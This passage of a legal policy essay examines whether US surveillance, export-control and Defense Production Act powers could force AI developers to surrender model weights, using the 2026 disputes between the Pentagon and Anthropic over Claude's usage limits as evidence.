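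The government could use a criminal warrant to obtain a US developer's weights in some cases. For example, prosecutors might suspect that a startup built its model from files stolen from a competitor. If the startup stored the model with a US cloud company in Frankfurt, a judge who found probable cause could issue a warrant requiring the cloud company to hand over the file. Longterm Wiki is therefore right that weights in European data centers "remain subject to US legal process". But an agency could not get such a warrant just because it wanted a better model, since it would have no crime to allege.

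The CLOUD Act gives providers one special ground for objecting. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht, a provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. Only Britain and Australia had such agreements when the site described the law. The objection is available only when the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, so it could not help an American developer in any country.

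### Secrecy and laws that have changed

Longterm Wiki lists gag orders among the features that make Section 702 important for AI. Companies do receive them, but a gag order restricts what a company may say about a demand without expanding the government's power to make one. The same is true of the secrecy that usually comes with a national security letter.

Secrecy is a good reason for outsiders to be less sure of their conclusions. Guariglia refers to the government's "mostly classified legal interpretations", and the FISC's reading of the phone records law shows how much such an interpretation can differ from what readers expect. But secret interpretations do not always favor the government. In a 2022 ruling that was also secret, the FISC found that an unnamed company did not have to obey part of a directive.

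Accounts can also become misleading when the law changes. Section 215's phrase "any tangible things" lapsed for new cases in March 2020, and a writer who still quotes it as current law makes business records orders look like an easy way to get a weights file. The Cologne opinion correctly explains that the broad version lapsed and that cloud companies fall outside the narrow version that remains.

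datenrecht's summary errs in the opposite direction. It reports that the business records provisions expired altogether, and it leaves out the exception for older investigations, which could still matter for weights. Descriptions of Section 702 from before June 2026 now need the same care, because the statute has since lapsed.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The government's conduct is also evidence. In both of its public disputes with Anthropic in 2026, it relied on powers unrelated to surveillance.

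The dispute with the Pentagon was over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused.

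In its account of that meeting, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, relayed a report that Hegseth wanted a signed document granting "full access" to the model. The same article describes the aim as access to Claude "without guardrails", so "full access" probably does not mean a copy of the weights. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) also described it as a demand to give up guardrails. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed their safeguards in the two disputed cases. The statement does not mention any demand for weights.

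The Pentagon also needed the weights less than an agency with no access to the model would. According to Amodei, Anthropic had already put its models on the government's classified networks and built custom models for national security customers, so copies of the weights must have been on computers serving those networks. The copies were there under a contract that limited their use, and the two sides were fighting over those limits.

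The strongest power Hegseth threatened to use was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explained that Title I let the president put government orders ahead of others, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". At the time, the act's latest extension ran through September 2026.

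Rozenshtein considered two demands. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could say it was asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of what it sold. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safety restrictions, that would look more like a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government demand.

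Rozenshtein did not discuss a demand for a copy of the weights, but the same reasoning applies. A developer that sells only access to a running model could argue that it does not supply copies. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could respond by citing the allocation power, which is very broadly worded but which presidents have barely used since the Korean War. The case would be close, but whenever the act is in force, it gives the government a better argument than FISA does because it does not require a foreign target.

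Officials had already used another part of the act to ask about weights. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of powerful models. Bullock and colleagues write that the reports had to cover who owned and possessed the weights and how the developers protected them. The order, since rescinded, did not require developers to hand over the weights. The provision behind it lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a government lawyer could try to use it to obtain the weights themselves.

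Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be labeled a supply-chain risk. Neither man cited any legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). The department later relied on two procurement statutes, identified in Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In March, a federal court in California blocked the designation under one of them. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's use of the other.

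These statutes let the department keep a supplier's products out of its systems. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, which is the opposite of acquiring it. The order was also narrower than it first sounded, because government lawyers told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

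Losing government business can still put heavy pressure on a company. Anthropic argued, in asking the appeals court to reconsider, that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

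### The export control directive and early access for testing

In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell its foreign users from its American ones in time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The government allowed a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

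According to HSF Kramer, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model. Export controls govern what a developer may provide to foreigners. They let the government cut off customers around the world within hours, but did not give it a copy of the weights or anything else.

The government has sought its own access to models through voluntary requests. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on such tests, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to provide early access. Evaluators can do much of this testing by sending questions to a running model, without holding its weights. HSF Kramer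 doubts that the reviews are truly voluntary, because the export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order, even though the company had given the government a preview.

### Pending bills and what secret orders could hide

Congress is considering much more direct powers. Bills pending in December 2026 would create new powers to evaluate and block AI models.

Legal scholars had already argued that this kind of control needs new legislation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that agencies could not set up an approval system for models until Congress gave them the power, because courts expect clear authorization from Congress on questions of such importance. Bullock and colleagues likewise concluded that existing law was not enough for a full system of tracking and licensing.

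The bills are weak evidence that existing surveillance law doesn't reach model weights, though. A senator who wants to stop dangerous releases needs a power to stop them, whether or not the FBI can already copy weights in secret. Congress also sometimes writes into law a power that the executive branch believes it already has, as it did with physical searches after the Ames case.

The disputes with Anthropic are somewhat more informative, because the Pentagon had reason to want Claude free of the company's control. It pursued that aim publicly, through contract terms and threats. But if an agency had served a FISA order on Anthropic in the same months, the order would have been secret, and the company could not have mentioned it in its public court filings.

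The Pentagon could have chosen other powers even if its lawyers thought FISA could reach weights. Minimization procedures would have limited the use of a copy obtained under FISA to foreign intelligence purposes, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful military work. It also would have wanted new versions and technical support, which seizing a file would not provide.

Government pressure can work without an order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has studied the Defense Production Act, on how "the availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result through consultation. A developer that gave in could share its weights under a confidential contract, and there would be no court order to find.
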